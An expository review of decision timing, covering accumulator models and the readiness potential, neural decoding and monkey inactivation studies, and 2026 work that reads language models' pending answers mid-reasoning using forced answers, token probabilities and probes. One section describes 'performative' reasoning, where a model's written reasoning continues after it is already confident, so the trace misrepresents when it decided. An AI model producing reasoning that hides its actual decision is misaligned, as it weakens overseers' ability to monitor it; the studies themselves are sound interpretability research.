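A coin can show how this works. Suppose someone flips a coin repeatedly, adds 1 to a total for heads and subtracts 1 for tails, and presses a button as soon as the total reaches 3. Nothing is being prepared, because each flip is as likely to lower the total as to raise it. Now take many trials, line them up at the press and average the totals:

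| Flips before the press | Average total |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 |

At the press, the total is 3 on every trial, because reaching 3 triggers the press. One flip earlier it must be 2, and a flip before that it must be 1, since a total of 3 would have ended the trial. Three flips before the press, the total is 0 on three-quarters of trials and 2 on the rest. The average therefore climbs toward the press even though the coin is fair. If we instead line up the trials at their start and count finished trials as staying at 3, the average total is 0 throughout.

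The climb also exaggerates how well the total predicts a press. The total is always 1 two flips before a press, but a total of 1 has only a 25% chance of leading to a press two flips later, because both flips have to be heads. A backward average leaves out the times the total reached 1 and fell again.

Schurger and colleagues' model is a leaky accumulator, like Usher and McClelland's but with a single total. The instruction to move at some point adds a weak, constant input, which brings the total close to a threshold but usually not over it. Random fluctuations then determine when it crosses. The researchers fitted the model to how long people waited before moving. When they aligned the simulated runs at the threshold crossing and averaged the activity leading up to it, the average had much the same shape as the readiness potential.

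They also tested a new prediction. If the activity fluctuates, people should respond faster to a signal that happens to come when the activity is near the threshold. While people were waiting to make a spontaneous movement, they sometimes heard a click, the signal to move at once. The fastest responses did follow a slow negative shift that had begun before the click. People could not know when the click would come, so this shift cannot have been preparation for that response.

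On this account, people commit to moving when the activity crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement and close to the time they report the urge. The earlier rise makes a movement more likely but does not guarantee one. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) found support for this by detecting the readiness potential in real time and using it to trigger a stop signal. People could still cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it began.

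Fried's decoder has a similar problem, because its training data came from periods that all ended in an urge. Suppose a decoder flags 80% of the moments 700 milliseconds before an urge and 20% of all other moments. If one moment in 20 comes 700 milliseconds before an urge, only 17% of the flags would be right. Fried and colleagues could also estimate the time of the urge to within a few hundred milliseconds, so the activity had some predictive value. But a person could still reach the same state and not go on to move.

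Random fluctuation explains Soon's result less well, because a leaky total loses each fluctuation quickly. If half of a fluctuation disappears every 1.5 seconds, only about 4% remains after seven seconds. A prediction that early must come from something that lasts longer, such as a preference carried over from earlier trials.

### Predicting choices from earlier choices

People who try to choose at random tend to switch too often. Suppose a participant presses left and right equally often but switches buttons on 60% of trials. An observer who always predicts the opposite of the last press will be right 60% of the time without any brain data. The observer can make this prediction as soon as the previous trial ends, which in Soon's experiment would be about 20 seconds before the next press. Guessing without using the sequence is still right only 50% of the time, so 60% accuracy looks like evidence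 that a decoder has read the upcoming choice from brain activity.

Soon and colleagues checked for this by counting how often participants pressed the same button once, twice or more in a row. Longer runs were rarer in an exponential pattern, which they took as a sign of random choices. However, a person who switches 60% of the time produces an exponential pattern too:

| Length of run | Switches on 50% of trials | Switches on 60% of trials |
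|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 3.8% |

The two people differ in how steeply the numbers fall, so the exponential shape alone does not rule out a habit of switching.

A second check is more convincing. The researchers could no longer decode a choice once the next trial had begun, so the early signals were probably not just traces of the previous press. Such traces would have to be strong to explain the result. If a participant switched on 60% of trials, a decoder that identified the previous press 75% of the time would predict the next one with only 55% accuracy (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4). But this check does not rule out a preference that builds up over several trials, like the slow biases in Mochol's monkeys.

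Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska (2012) ran similar free-choice experiments and trained a classifier only on participants' earlier responses. It predicted the next response about as accurately as the decoders of frontopolar activity had. This shows that 50% was too low a baseline for those decoders, but not that they relied on the participants' habits.

A fairer baseline is the best prediction that a model can make on held-out trials from earlier choices, their outcomes and anything the participant has already seen. The neural data are informative about a new decision only if adding them improves on that model. Maoz and colleagues used a measure that makes the effect of the baseline clear:

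Proportion explained = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In their example, a monkey looks left on 65% of trials and a neuron predicts 75% of its choices. The proportion explained is 0.10/0.35, or 0.29, but it would be 0.50 if the baseline were 50%. For a decoder that is right 62% of the time, the proportion is 0.24 against a baseline of 50%, but only 0.05 against a baseline of 60%, which anyone could achieve for the participant who tends to switch.

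Experimenters can also make habits less useful for prediction. *Prefrontal Contribution to Decision-Making under Free-Choice Conditions* describes a task in which monkeys chose freely between two targets whose locations changed unpredictably from trial to trial. The monkeys' tendency to repeat the same choice almost disappeared.

Even when a prediction decoded from neural activity beats this baseline, it may reflect a bias rather than a decision. The same is true of an answer decoded from a language model before it reasons. An experimenter can distinguish the two by introducing information that calls for a different choice. *Determining Monkey Free Choice Long before the Choice Is Made* reports prefrontal activity that predicted a free choice with 55% accuracy, where chance was 33%. The preference emerged about 900 milliseconds before the stimulus. On other trials, the stimulus required the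 monkeys to repeat their previous choice. They performed well on those trials, so they had not yet committed to a choice when the preference appeared.

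## Stimulating and silencing the areas that predict choice

Researchers test whether the neurons that predict a choice also help cause it by exciting them with an electric current or silencing them with a drug. In monkeys, the areas that predict choices best do not always affect them most.

### Stimulating LIP

Hanks and colleagues stimulated LIP at 24 sites in two monkeys, B and S, during the reaction-time dot task. They placed one target in the response field of the neurons near the electrode. On a random half of the trials, they applied 200 pulses a second, at 10 to 20 microamperes, from when the dots appeared until the monkey moved its eyes.

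The monkeys chose the response-field target slightly more often when the current was on. They also chose it faster, and chose the other target more slowly. The researchers expressed each effect as the extra coherence toward the response-field target that would have changed behaviour by the same amount:

| Effect of the current | Monkey B | Monkey S |
|---|---|---|
| More choices of the response-field target | 2.1% | 1.0% |
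| Faster choices of that target | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Slower choices of the other target | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The current never triggered a saccade by itself. It also did not change how quickly the monkeys looked at a single target when they had nothing to decide, so it probably influenced the decision and not just the eye movement.

Stimulating MT in monkey B affected choices more than stimulating LIP did, even with a current of only 5 microamperes. It raised the share of choices in the neurons' preferred direction by 13.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for LIP. A diffusion model can explain why the effect was larger in MT, even though LIP is closer to the response. In the model, extra activity in MT acts as extra evidence at every moment, so its effect accumulates, while extra activity in LIP only adds a fixed amount to the total.

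In monkey B, average LIP firing rose by 27 spikes per second over the course of a decision. If the current added 5 spikes per second, the total would start 5/27, or about 19%, of the way to the bound. In the fitted model, it started 17% of the way there. When the dots favour neither direction, this head start raises the chance of choosing the response-field target from 50% to 58%. MT stimulation is modelled as an extra 9.3% coherence, which raises the chance of choosing the preferred direction to 67%.

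An electric current can also excite other areas through the fibres that connect them to LIP, so those areas may have produced some of the effect. A drug that acts only on cell bodies avoids this problem.

### Silencing MT and LIP

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, used muscimol to silence neurons in MT or LIP in two monkeys that judged about a second of motion. They chose sites where they had found many typical MT or LIP neurons, and infused an average of 56 micrograms per session. Using electrodes at least a millimetre away, they confirmed that the neurons had gone silent. They estimated that the silenced region extended at least 2.5 millimetres from the injection.

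They also measured each neuron's choice probability, which is how well its activity predicts the choice when the stimulus is identical (0.5 is chance).

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Silencing sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity to motion | −68.5% | −3.7% (not statistically significant) |

After the MT infusions, the monkeys' judgments recovered when the researchers moved the stimulus to a part of the screen covered by unaffected MT neurons, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys less alert. Silencing LIP caused no detectable bias toward either target. It also made no clear difference in six further sessions with both targets on the affected side, where the other hemisphere's LIP should have been less able to compensate.

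The LIP infusions did change behaviour in a different task. When the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often, and their eyes landed 0.36 degrees further from it.

Decoding accuracy does not rank areas by their causal importance, because neurons that predict a choice poorly can affect it more than neurons that predict it well. Suppose the choice depends on the summed activity of 100 independent MT neurons. Each neuron's correlation with the sum is 1/√100, or 0.1, so an observer who knew only whether one neuron fired more than usual would guess the choice correctly 53% of the time. An LIP neuron that received the whole sum would predict the choice almost perfectly. But if other areas receive the same sum, silencing LIP might change nothing, whereas silencing MT would remove the evidence.

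Katz and colleagues could still have missed a contribution from LIP. They always showed the motion for the same length of time, so they could not measure how long the monkeys deliberated, and Hanks and colleagues had found larger effects on reaction times than on choices. Katz and colleagues also placed a target, but not the motion stimulus, in the affected part of the visual field.

Yang Zhou and David Freedman (2019) compared these two arrangements. According to the University of Chicago, monkeys in their task looked at a green spot if the dots moved up and to the left, and at a red spot if the dots moved the opposite way. Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* reports that silencing the area impaired decisions most when the stimuli were in the affected part of the visual field. Freedman concluded that the area may matter even more for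 interpreting what a monkey sees than for planning its next action.

The type of response matters too. *Motor role of parietal cortex in a monkey model of hemispatial neglect* compared choices monkeys made with their eyes and with their arms, and found that silencing LIP specifically biased the eye movements. Whether LIP contributes to a decision may therefore depend on where the stimulus is and how the animal responds.

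### Deficits that disappear with practice

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced LIP in one hemisphere in each of four monkeys and tracked how their choices changed over each session. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three monkeys received muscimol, usually 160 micrograms per session, which was nearly three times Katz and colleagues' average dose. Jeurissen and colleagues estimate that this silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as in Katz's study. In the fourth monkey, they used a virus to make LIP neurons sensitive to another drug, clozapine.

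In the first 100 trials after the first muscimol infusion, or after a high dose of clozapine, every monkey chose the target on the affected side less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, the monkeys were at first correct on about 60% of trials when the correct target was on the affected side, compared with 80 to 100% when it was on the other side. The bias had almost disappeared by 500 trials. The three monkeys that received muscimol also started later sessions with a weaker bias, even though the sessions were days apart.

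The electrodes showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout the session. When the researchers later offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side, both still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side. The monkeys had therefore overcome the bias in the trained task but not in general.

Selecting sessions with a clear initial bias exaggerates the decline within them, because some of that early bias is due to chance. But the decline across sessions did not depend on this selection, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

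An average over many sessions can hide an effect that fades like this. Suppose silencing LIP initially lowers the log odds of choosing the affected side by 1. With no evidence either way, the monkey would choose that side 27% of the time instead of 50%. Suppose the effect then shrinks steadily to zero over 500 trials within each session, and each session starts with half the effect of the one before. Over the first 400 trials of 12 sessions, about as much data as Katz and colleagues had from one monkey, the average shift would be 0.1. That would lower a 50% chance to 47.5%, which is easy to miss.

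An area may contribute to choices even if silencing it has no detectable effect. Other areas may take over its role before there are enough trials to detect the loss, or they may already have been doing the same job.

It is less clear that compensation explains Katz and colleagues' result. They looked for it within and across sessions and found no sign of it. In 13 of the 21 LIP sessions, the monkeys had also worked during the infusion, again with no systematic change. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller infusions spared enough LIP neurons to weaken the effect and speed up compensation. In one of their own sessions, they infused only 8 microlitres of muscimol solution, close to Katz and colleagues' average of 7.4, and saw no effect on behaviour. However, this was the monkey's fourth session, when the effect should have been weaker anyway.

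In *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, monkeys with one LIP silenced sometimes still chose a target on the affected side. On those trials, imaging showed increased activity in several frontal, parietal and temporal areas of both hemispheres. These increases may have compensated for the silencing by helping the monkeys choose that target, but imaging alone cannot establish this.

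The temporary bias could also arise because suddenly silencing LIP disrupts other areas that normally receive its signals, even if those areas do most of the processing for the decision. The bias would then fade as they adjusted. Jeurissen and colleagues acknowledge that silencing tissue can affect a function that the tissue doesn't itself perform. Their results are good evidence that LIP normally influences these decisions, but weaker evidence that it accumulates the evidence for them.

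### Ending deliberation in the superior colliculus

Silencing the superior colliculus can alter monkeys' perceptual decisions as well as their eye movements, according to the review *The Superior Colliculus*. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports simultaneous recordings from LIP and colliculus neurons that responded to the same target in the reaction-time dot task. The recordings suggest that the colliculus helps to end deliberation.

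A brief pulse of motion had a lasting effect on LIP activity, as in Huk and Shadlen's experiment, but a much shorter effect on the colliculus. The colliculus fired a large burst just before each saccade, but on about 10% of trials it also fired smaller bursts while the monkey was still deliberating. These smaller bursts tended to coincide with sharp rises in LIP activity. They accompanied 18% of the largest rises, but occurred in only 2% of randomly chosen 100-millisecond periods.

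The researchers propose that the colliculus ends a decision when LIP activity is both high and rising sharply. A sharp rise from a low level might cause a burst too weak to trigger a saccade. Consistent with this, the level and the rise together predicted a saccade in the next 50 to 150 milliseconds better than either did alone.

To test the proposal, they injected 1 to 2 micrograms of muscimol into the colliculus on one side. If the colliculus applies the bound for the target on the opposite side, impairing it should have the same effect as raising that bound. The monkeys should choose the affected target less often and more slowly. They should also become more sensitive to the motion, because they would gather more evidence before answering.

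All three changes occurred. Choices of the affected target slowed by an average of 180 milliseconds, whereas simple saccades to it slowed by only about 50, so slower eye movements could not account for the whole delay. In the fitted model, the bound for that target rose by 32%, compared with 7% after saline injections. The higher bound did not fully explain the results, because the fit also required a bias in the evidence.

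Changes in LIP activity support this account. Before saccades to the affected target, LIP's average firing rate reached 26 spikes per second instead of 21. Sharp rises in LIP activity were about as common as before, but they were less closely timed to the saccade. LIP seems to have kept accumulating evidence past the level that would normally have ended the decision.

Jun and colleagues (2021) also silenced the colliculus on one side. Their monkeys chose the affected target less often but showed no signs of a higher bound. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* suggests that Jun's monkeys may not have been accumulating evidence to a bound, but this is speculative, and the results could differ for other reasons. Both experiments support a causal role for the colliculus but leave some doubt about whether it mainly affects the stopping rule or the balance between the options.

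The colliculus is also unlikely to end every kind of decision. The researchers think it more likely that each decision ends in the circuits that carry out the chosen action. For a reach, those circuits would include different areas.

### Why so many areas predict the choice

Choice-related activity is widespread in the brain. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), the International Brain Laboratory recorded more than 600,000 neurons in 279 brain areas of mice that turned a wheel to report which side of a screen a pattern was on. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and some midbrain and hindbrain areas also carried information about the choice. In rats, Luo and colleagues (2025) recorded decision-related activity in both the frontal cortex and the striatum.

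Movement preparation accounts for some of this. A mouse about to turn a wheel may already be tensing muscles and shifting its posture, and signals about these changes reach much of the brain. Even an abstract judgment can involve the movement system. Rosen and Freedman (2025), in *Multiplexing of cognitive encoding by oculomotor networks leads to incidental gaze shifts*, found small eye movements in monkeys sorting stimuli into categories. The eye movements depended on activity in the colliculus but not in LIP, and were absent in a similar task without categories. Signals about such movements could allow a decoder to read the judgment from an area that did not contribute to it.

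Feedback can also carry information about a choice to areas that supplied the evidence for it. If activity in a frontal area begins to shift toward a rightward choice and this signal travels back to visual cortex, the activity of visual neurons will predict that choice without having caused it. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* separated the effects of stimulus and choice on individual neurons in monkeys, and notes that choice probabilities may come from such feedback.

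Silencing neurons in an area can help show whether its choice-related activity contributes to the choice or reflects feedback from other areas. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes experiments that measured slow voltage signals in monkeys' visual cortex before and after silencing local spiking. If the voltage still predicts the choice when local neurons are silent, that information must come from elsewhere.

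Two areas will also both predict the choice if they receive the same evidence or the same signal about attention, even if neither drives the other. In LIP, for instance, some of the gradual climb in activity might come from attention moving from the dots to the chosen target after another area has made the decision.

Several areas may each affect a different part of the decision process. In *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys*, Branam, Gold and Ding (2024) combined recording and electrical stimulation to show that this small structure deep in the brain contributes to decisions about motion.

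Experiments in rats and mice show that it is hard to predict from recordings what silencing an area will do. Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, silenced two areas of rat cortex whose activity follows the accumulated evidence in a clicks task. Silencing the frontal orienting fields substantially impaired the rats' decisions. Silencing the posterior parietal cortex had little effect on them, though it did affect free choices, as in Katz and colleagues' monkeys.

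In mice that accumulated visual evidence, however, *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* reports deficits after silencing various cortical areas. The mice gave less weight to evidence from certain periods, which differed depending on the area silenced. The difference from the rats could be due to the species, the task or the method. The researchers silenced the mice's cortex with light for only part of a trial, which leaves less time for compensation than a drug that lasts for hours. Even such brief silencing may not prevent compensation, since Jeurissen and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys compensated for the suppression of MT neurons within a single trial.

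## Reading a language model's pending answer while it reasons

An experimenter can interrupt a monkey's decision only once, because the animal's answer ends the trial. With a language model, researchers can stop the reasoning after any sentence, see which answer the model gives, and let it resume from that point, unaffected by the interruption. In 2026, several groups used this and related methods to find out when a model settles on its answer. Most found that it settles well before it stops writing, but how long before depends a good deal on how they defined settling.

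### Scoring both answers at every token

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can therefore calculate how likely it is to write a given phrase next, even if it goes on to write something else. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, compared two possible final lines, "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no". At each token before the verdict, they calculated:

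δ = ln P(yes line) − ln P(no line)

Both probabilities can be tiny, because the model may be in the middle of a sum and far from a verdict. If they are 0.0008 and 0.0001, δ is ln 8, or about 2.1. δ is the log odds of "yes" if the model had to write one of the two lines immediately. The researchers computed it directly from the model's probabilities, so they did not need to train a decoder.

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, four numbers and asked whether the total was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and the verdict. They counted the model as committed from the first token at which δ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2 (88%), as long as the favoured answer did not flip again before the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens between that token and the verdict.

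| Version of the task | Correct verdicts | Mean lead | Accuracy of a simple real-time rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the total even? | 100% | 17 tokens | 52% |
| Same question, reworded | 100% | 20 tokens | 52% |
| Same question, "affirmative" or "negative" | 100% | 17 tokens | 51% |
| Is the first pair's sum larger than the second's? | 84% | 31 tokens | 95% |

A few long leads raise these averages. For the three versions about even totals, the median lead was 9 or 10 tokens. By a rough count, the model has just written the total at that point, and the total's last digit settles the question. In a second run with stricter control of the format, the mean lead in these versions fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens, about the distance from the word "even" or "odd" to the verdict. Much of the lead may therefore be the time the model takes to fill in the template after the text already shows the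 answer. The comparison task still had a lead of 14 tokens in the stricter run, perhaps because the model can often identify the larger pair before adding anything up.

The model also gave ten wrong verdicts on the comparison task. In eight of them, δ had settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before the verdict. δ therefore tracks the answer the model will give rather than the correct one.

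Commitment can be identified only in hindsight, because the favoured answer might flip again before the response ends. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that could work in real time, which stopped at the first token where δ was at least 2 in either direction and had kept the same sign for three tokens. If δ were calibrated, the favoured answer would be right at least 88% of the time at that point. On the questions about even totals, it was right about half the time, because δ could strongly favour one verdict before the model had added up the numbers. Rules tuned on other responses were right on 90 to 100% of new ones in the stricter run, but most of these rules stopped only when the model was well over halfway to the verdict.

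The researchers then tested whether a linear decoder could recover δ from the hidden state at a single token. When they trained and tested the decoder on the same version of the task, the correlation between decoded and actual values was 0.93 to 0.96. When they trained it on the other versions and tested it on the reworded question, the correlation fell to 0.38–0.44. A decoder trained on all three versions about even totals worked well on each. The hidden states therefore contain information about δ in every version, but a decoder trained on one prompt may fail on another that asks the same thing.

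### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Exact scoring is practical when there are only a few possible answers, but the answer to a maths problem could be any number. For these problems, researchers cut off the reasoning after a sentence, add a marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model writes next, which is called a forced answer.

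In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced three Qwen3 models to answer partway through their reasoning on multiple-choice questions, maths problems, search queries and choices between software tools. Averaged over these tasks, the 4B model's forced answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Multiple-choice and maths traces also contained about three brief flips each, in which the answer changed and reverted within a few sentences. Datta and colleagues regard these flips as noise, and their smoothing method ignores a new answer until it has lasted several sentences.

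In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied cases where reasoning made a difference. They excluded traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 50 percentage points. They measured confidence as the probability of the forced answer's first token. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B on problems in maths, logic and science.

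In gpt-oss-20b's maths traces, confidence was usually near either its starting level or its final level. The largest gain in confidence from a single sentence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the point of largest gain the commitment boundary. Gemma reached it after 13 to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in every trace.

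Many gpt-oss-20b traces passed through other confident answers before the boundary. These traces averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. When the model solved the same maths problem several times, it tended to try the same wrong answers along the way. Sentences that began with "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a reader could not use them to tell whether the model had settled on an answer.

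The researchers also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition maths problems, by up to 5 in either direction. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

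Part of this gap comes from the design. When the researchers corrupted the early reasoning, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had only damaged text to work from. When they corrupted the later reasoning, the model could still read the intact early part. The sentence at the boundary may also state the answer, in which case changing its numbers would change the answer directly. The later text does have some effect, since corrupting half its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

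On some problems, models rarely settle on an answer early. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports results from forcing models to answer partway through multi-digit arithmetic. Halfway through the reasoning, at most 19% of traces had reached a correct answer that they then kept, and 80% of the way through, at most 44% had. A model that has to work out an answer digit by digit presumably cannot settle on it until it has done most of the calculation.

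A looser definition of settling makes models appear to settle earlier. *Drop the Act* (2026) counts a model as committed from the first sentence after which its forced answer is correct, even if later forced answers are wrong. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random each time would have a 76% chance of being correct after at least one of five sentences, and it would count as committed from its first correct guess.

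### How abrupt is the jump?

Scalena and colleagues measured confidence as a probability, which can make a steady change look sudden. If the log odds rise at a constant rate from −5 (a probability of 0.7%) to +5 (99.3%), the probability is below 10% or above 90% for more than half of that time. Finding mostly low and high probabilities is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change.

The factor of 4.6 is better evidence. The table shows what happens if the log odds rise from −5 to +5 in equal steps, one per sentence.

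| Sentences needed | Largest gain in probability | Second-largest gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27 points | 21 points | 1.3 |
| 5 | 46 points | 22 points | 2.1 |
| 3 | 68 points | 15 points | 4.5 |

A steady rise over nine sentences would not give a ratio close to 4.6. Equal steps would produce that ratio only if the whole change happened in about three sentences, which is still quick in a trace of several hundred tokens. But the ratio exaggerates how much one sentence stands out. If each of the other sentences moves the log odds by 1, a sentence that moves them by 2.6 across the middle is enough to produce a ratio of 4.6.

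The choice of traces also favours large jumps, because each trace had to gain at least 50 points of confidence somewhere. The evidence therefore supports a fairly rapid change in these traces, but not necessarily a single decisive sentence. Plotting the same traces in log odds would help settle this.

### The answer now and the answer later

A forced answer is the one a model would give if it had to stop reasoning at that point, which may differ from the answer its reasoning is leading to. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured both. They took 379 points at which a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a correct forced answer to a maths problem. From each point they let the model continue four times, choosing tokens with some randomness. Without randomness, the model would always pick the most probable token and repeat the same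 ending, whether or not its answer was settled.

The continuations ended with a wrong answer 3.6% of the time. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points, and a few problems accounted for most of the wrong answers. So when this model's forced answer was correct, its final answer usually was too.

Forced answers and final answers differed when Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction. At 90 of the points, they added a sentence in which the model seemed to notice an error and stated a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct only 32% of the time and repeated the wrong answer 64% of the time. When allowed to continue reasoning, it ended up correct 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as without the insertion. Someone who saw only the forced answers would have concluded that the model had changed its mind.

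When a model is made to answer partway through its reasoning, the answer can depend heavily on the last sentence before the interruption. If the answer changes from one point to the next, the model may have changed direction, or it may just be repeating something it has written and would soon have rejected. Running several continuations from the same point helps to tell these apart.

Zhou and colleagues also explain why long reasoning can seem to make answers worse. In the 1.5B model, the accuracy of forced answers among traces still running fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The average fell because the model finished easy problems early, so a growing share of the remaining problems were hard. When the researchers followed the same traces from one measurement to the next, accuracy rose by a total of 8.5 points.

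Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's intermediate layers by calculating which token each layer would favour if it were the last. This method may detect only the word the model is about to write. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a maths problem in which the probability of the answer jumped from 0 to 1 at the step where Qwen2.5-14B wrote it down, even though it had done the relevant reasoning in the previous step.

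### What a probe detects before a reader does

A trained probe can track the pending answer without interrupting the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They compared the probes with forced answers and with a separate language model that used only the reasoning so far to predict which of four options the first model would choose. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science.

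A linear probe that used one token at a time predicted R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux with an average accuracy of 32% over the whole trace, little better than chance. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token written so far, reached 88%. The answer is apparently present at only some tokens, so a probe has to learn which ones. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28%, so the first attention probe was probably not computing the answers itself.

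On the recall questions, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, long before the reader could. On the science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved together in R1. This contrast was weaker in GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps working through a question without revealing that it is already confident of the answer.

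The apparent size of the gap depends partly on the reader's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told the reader not to solve the question itself and to make no prediction unless the text clearly favoured an option. A reader free to use its own knowledge would do much better on recall questions, since anyone who knows the right answer can usually predict what a strong model will say. As with strong motion in the dot task, a fairer test would measure how much the probes add to what a knowledgeable reader could guess.

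The researchers also had a language model mark the points where the reasoning backtracked, reconsidered or reached a sudden insight. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on recall questions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These traces had 0.020 such points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. These points are therefore more common when the answer is less certain, which suggests they are not just a habit of style.

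But the timing of reconsiderations did not reliably match changes in the decoded answer. On recall questions, R1's reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence, but this was not true on science questions. The results also varied with the model and the length of the window. A sentence that begins with "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model is uncertain about the question, but poor evidence that its answer is changing at that moment.

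Larger models seem to settle on an answer earlier when given the same questions. The best probe's average accuracy on recall questions rose from 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 to 73% for a 32-billion-parameter version and 88% for the full model. The larger models can presumably answer more of the questions without reasoning. The probes may also account for some of the difference, because Boppana and colleagues tuned the probe design on the full model.

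The forced answers were less reliable in the smaller models, which had 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their accuracy fell in the second half of the reasoning, while the probes' accuracy did not. This may be because models are rarely cut off suddenly during training.

All the models in these studies have published weights. Many leading commercial models do not, so outside researchers cannot train probes on their hidden states, and it is uncertain whether the trend with model size extends to them.

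### An agent choosing its next move

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal, moving up, down, left or right at each step. The researchers forced it to choose a direction at up to 80 points in its reasoning for each of 1,276 moves.

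The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The favoured move changed six times on average, and the median position of the last change was 49% of the way through. In the 753 cases where the text clearly announced a choice, the favoured move had settled a median of 523 tokens earlier. However, only 37% of moves settled before the text first mentioned any direction as a candidate.

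Okcu and colleagues describe the process as gradual, whereas Scalena and colleagues found a sharp boundary in the same model. The two results are compatible because sudden changes that happen at different times produce a gradual rise when averaged, as they do in firing rates.

The model's pending answer could settle halfway through by chance, so settling does not by itself show that the model has committed. A random walk between two options, with each step equally likely to favour either one, never commits to an answer. If we check it 80 times, the leader changes about five times on average, and in half of all walks the last change comes before the midpoint. The agent's figures are close to these, although it had four options. The average probability of the eventual winner would also rise in a random walk, because we choose the winner by which option leads at the end.

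The agent became more stable than such a walk late in its reasoning. In the last tenth, its favoured move changed between neighbouring points 1.9% of the time, compared with about 3.7% for the walk. But when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance of a later change.

Some of the early settling came from a bias toward moving right. Before any reasoning, the model gave its eventual move a probability of 0.66 when that move was right, but only 0.14 when it was up or down. Moves to the right also settled earliest, at a median of 39% of the way through the reasoning, and moves down settled latest, at 61%. When the reasoning happens to agree with an initial bias, the model appears to have decided early.

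To test whether the preference could still change, the researchers added a sentence saying that the second-favourite move was correct. The forced choice switched to that move every time if the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if it had a probability of 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases. Stronger preferences were therefore harder to change, but even strong ones often changed. However, these were forced choices, and the model might have rejected the suggestion if it had kept reasoning, as the smaller model usually did after a false correction.

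### Stopping the reasoning early

If a model's answer has settled, the model could stop reasoning to save computation, which researchers call early exit. Early exit also tests measurements of the pending answer in practice, because stopping too soon reduces accuracy.

| Study | Model and task | Reasoning saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, four kinds of task | 500 tokens per query | 2% lower |
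| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, maths, quick to stop | 39% | 89% of the original |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, maths, slower to stop | 26% | 98% of the original |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, recall questions | 68% | 97% of the original |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, science questions | 50% | 97% of the original |

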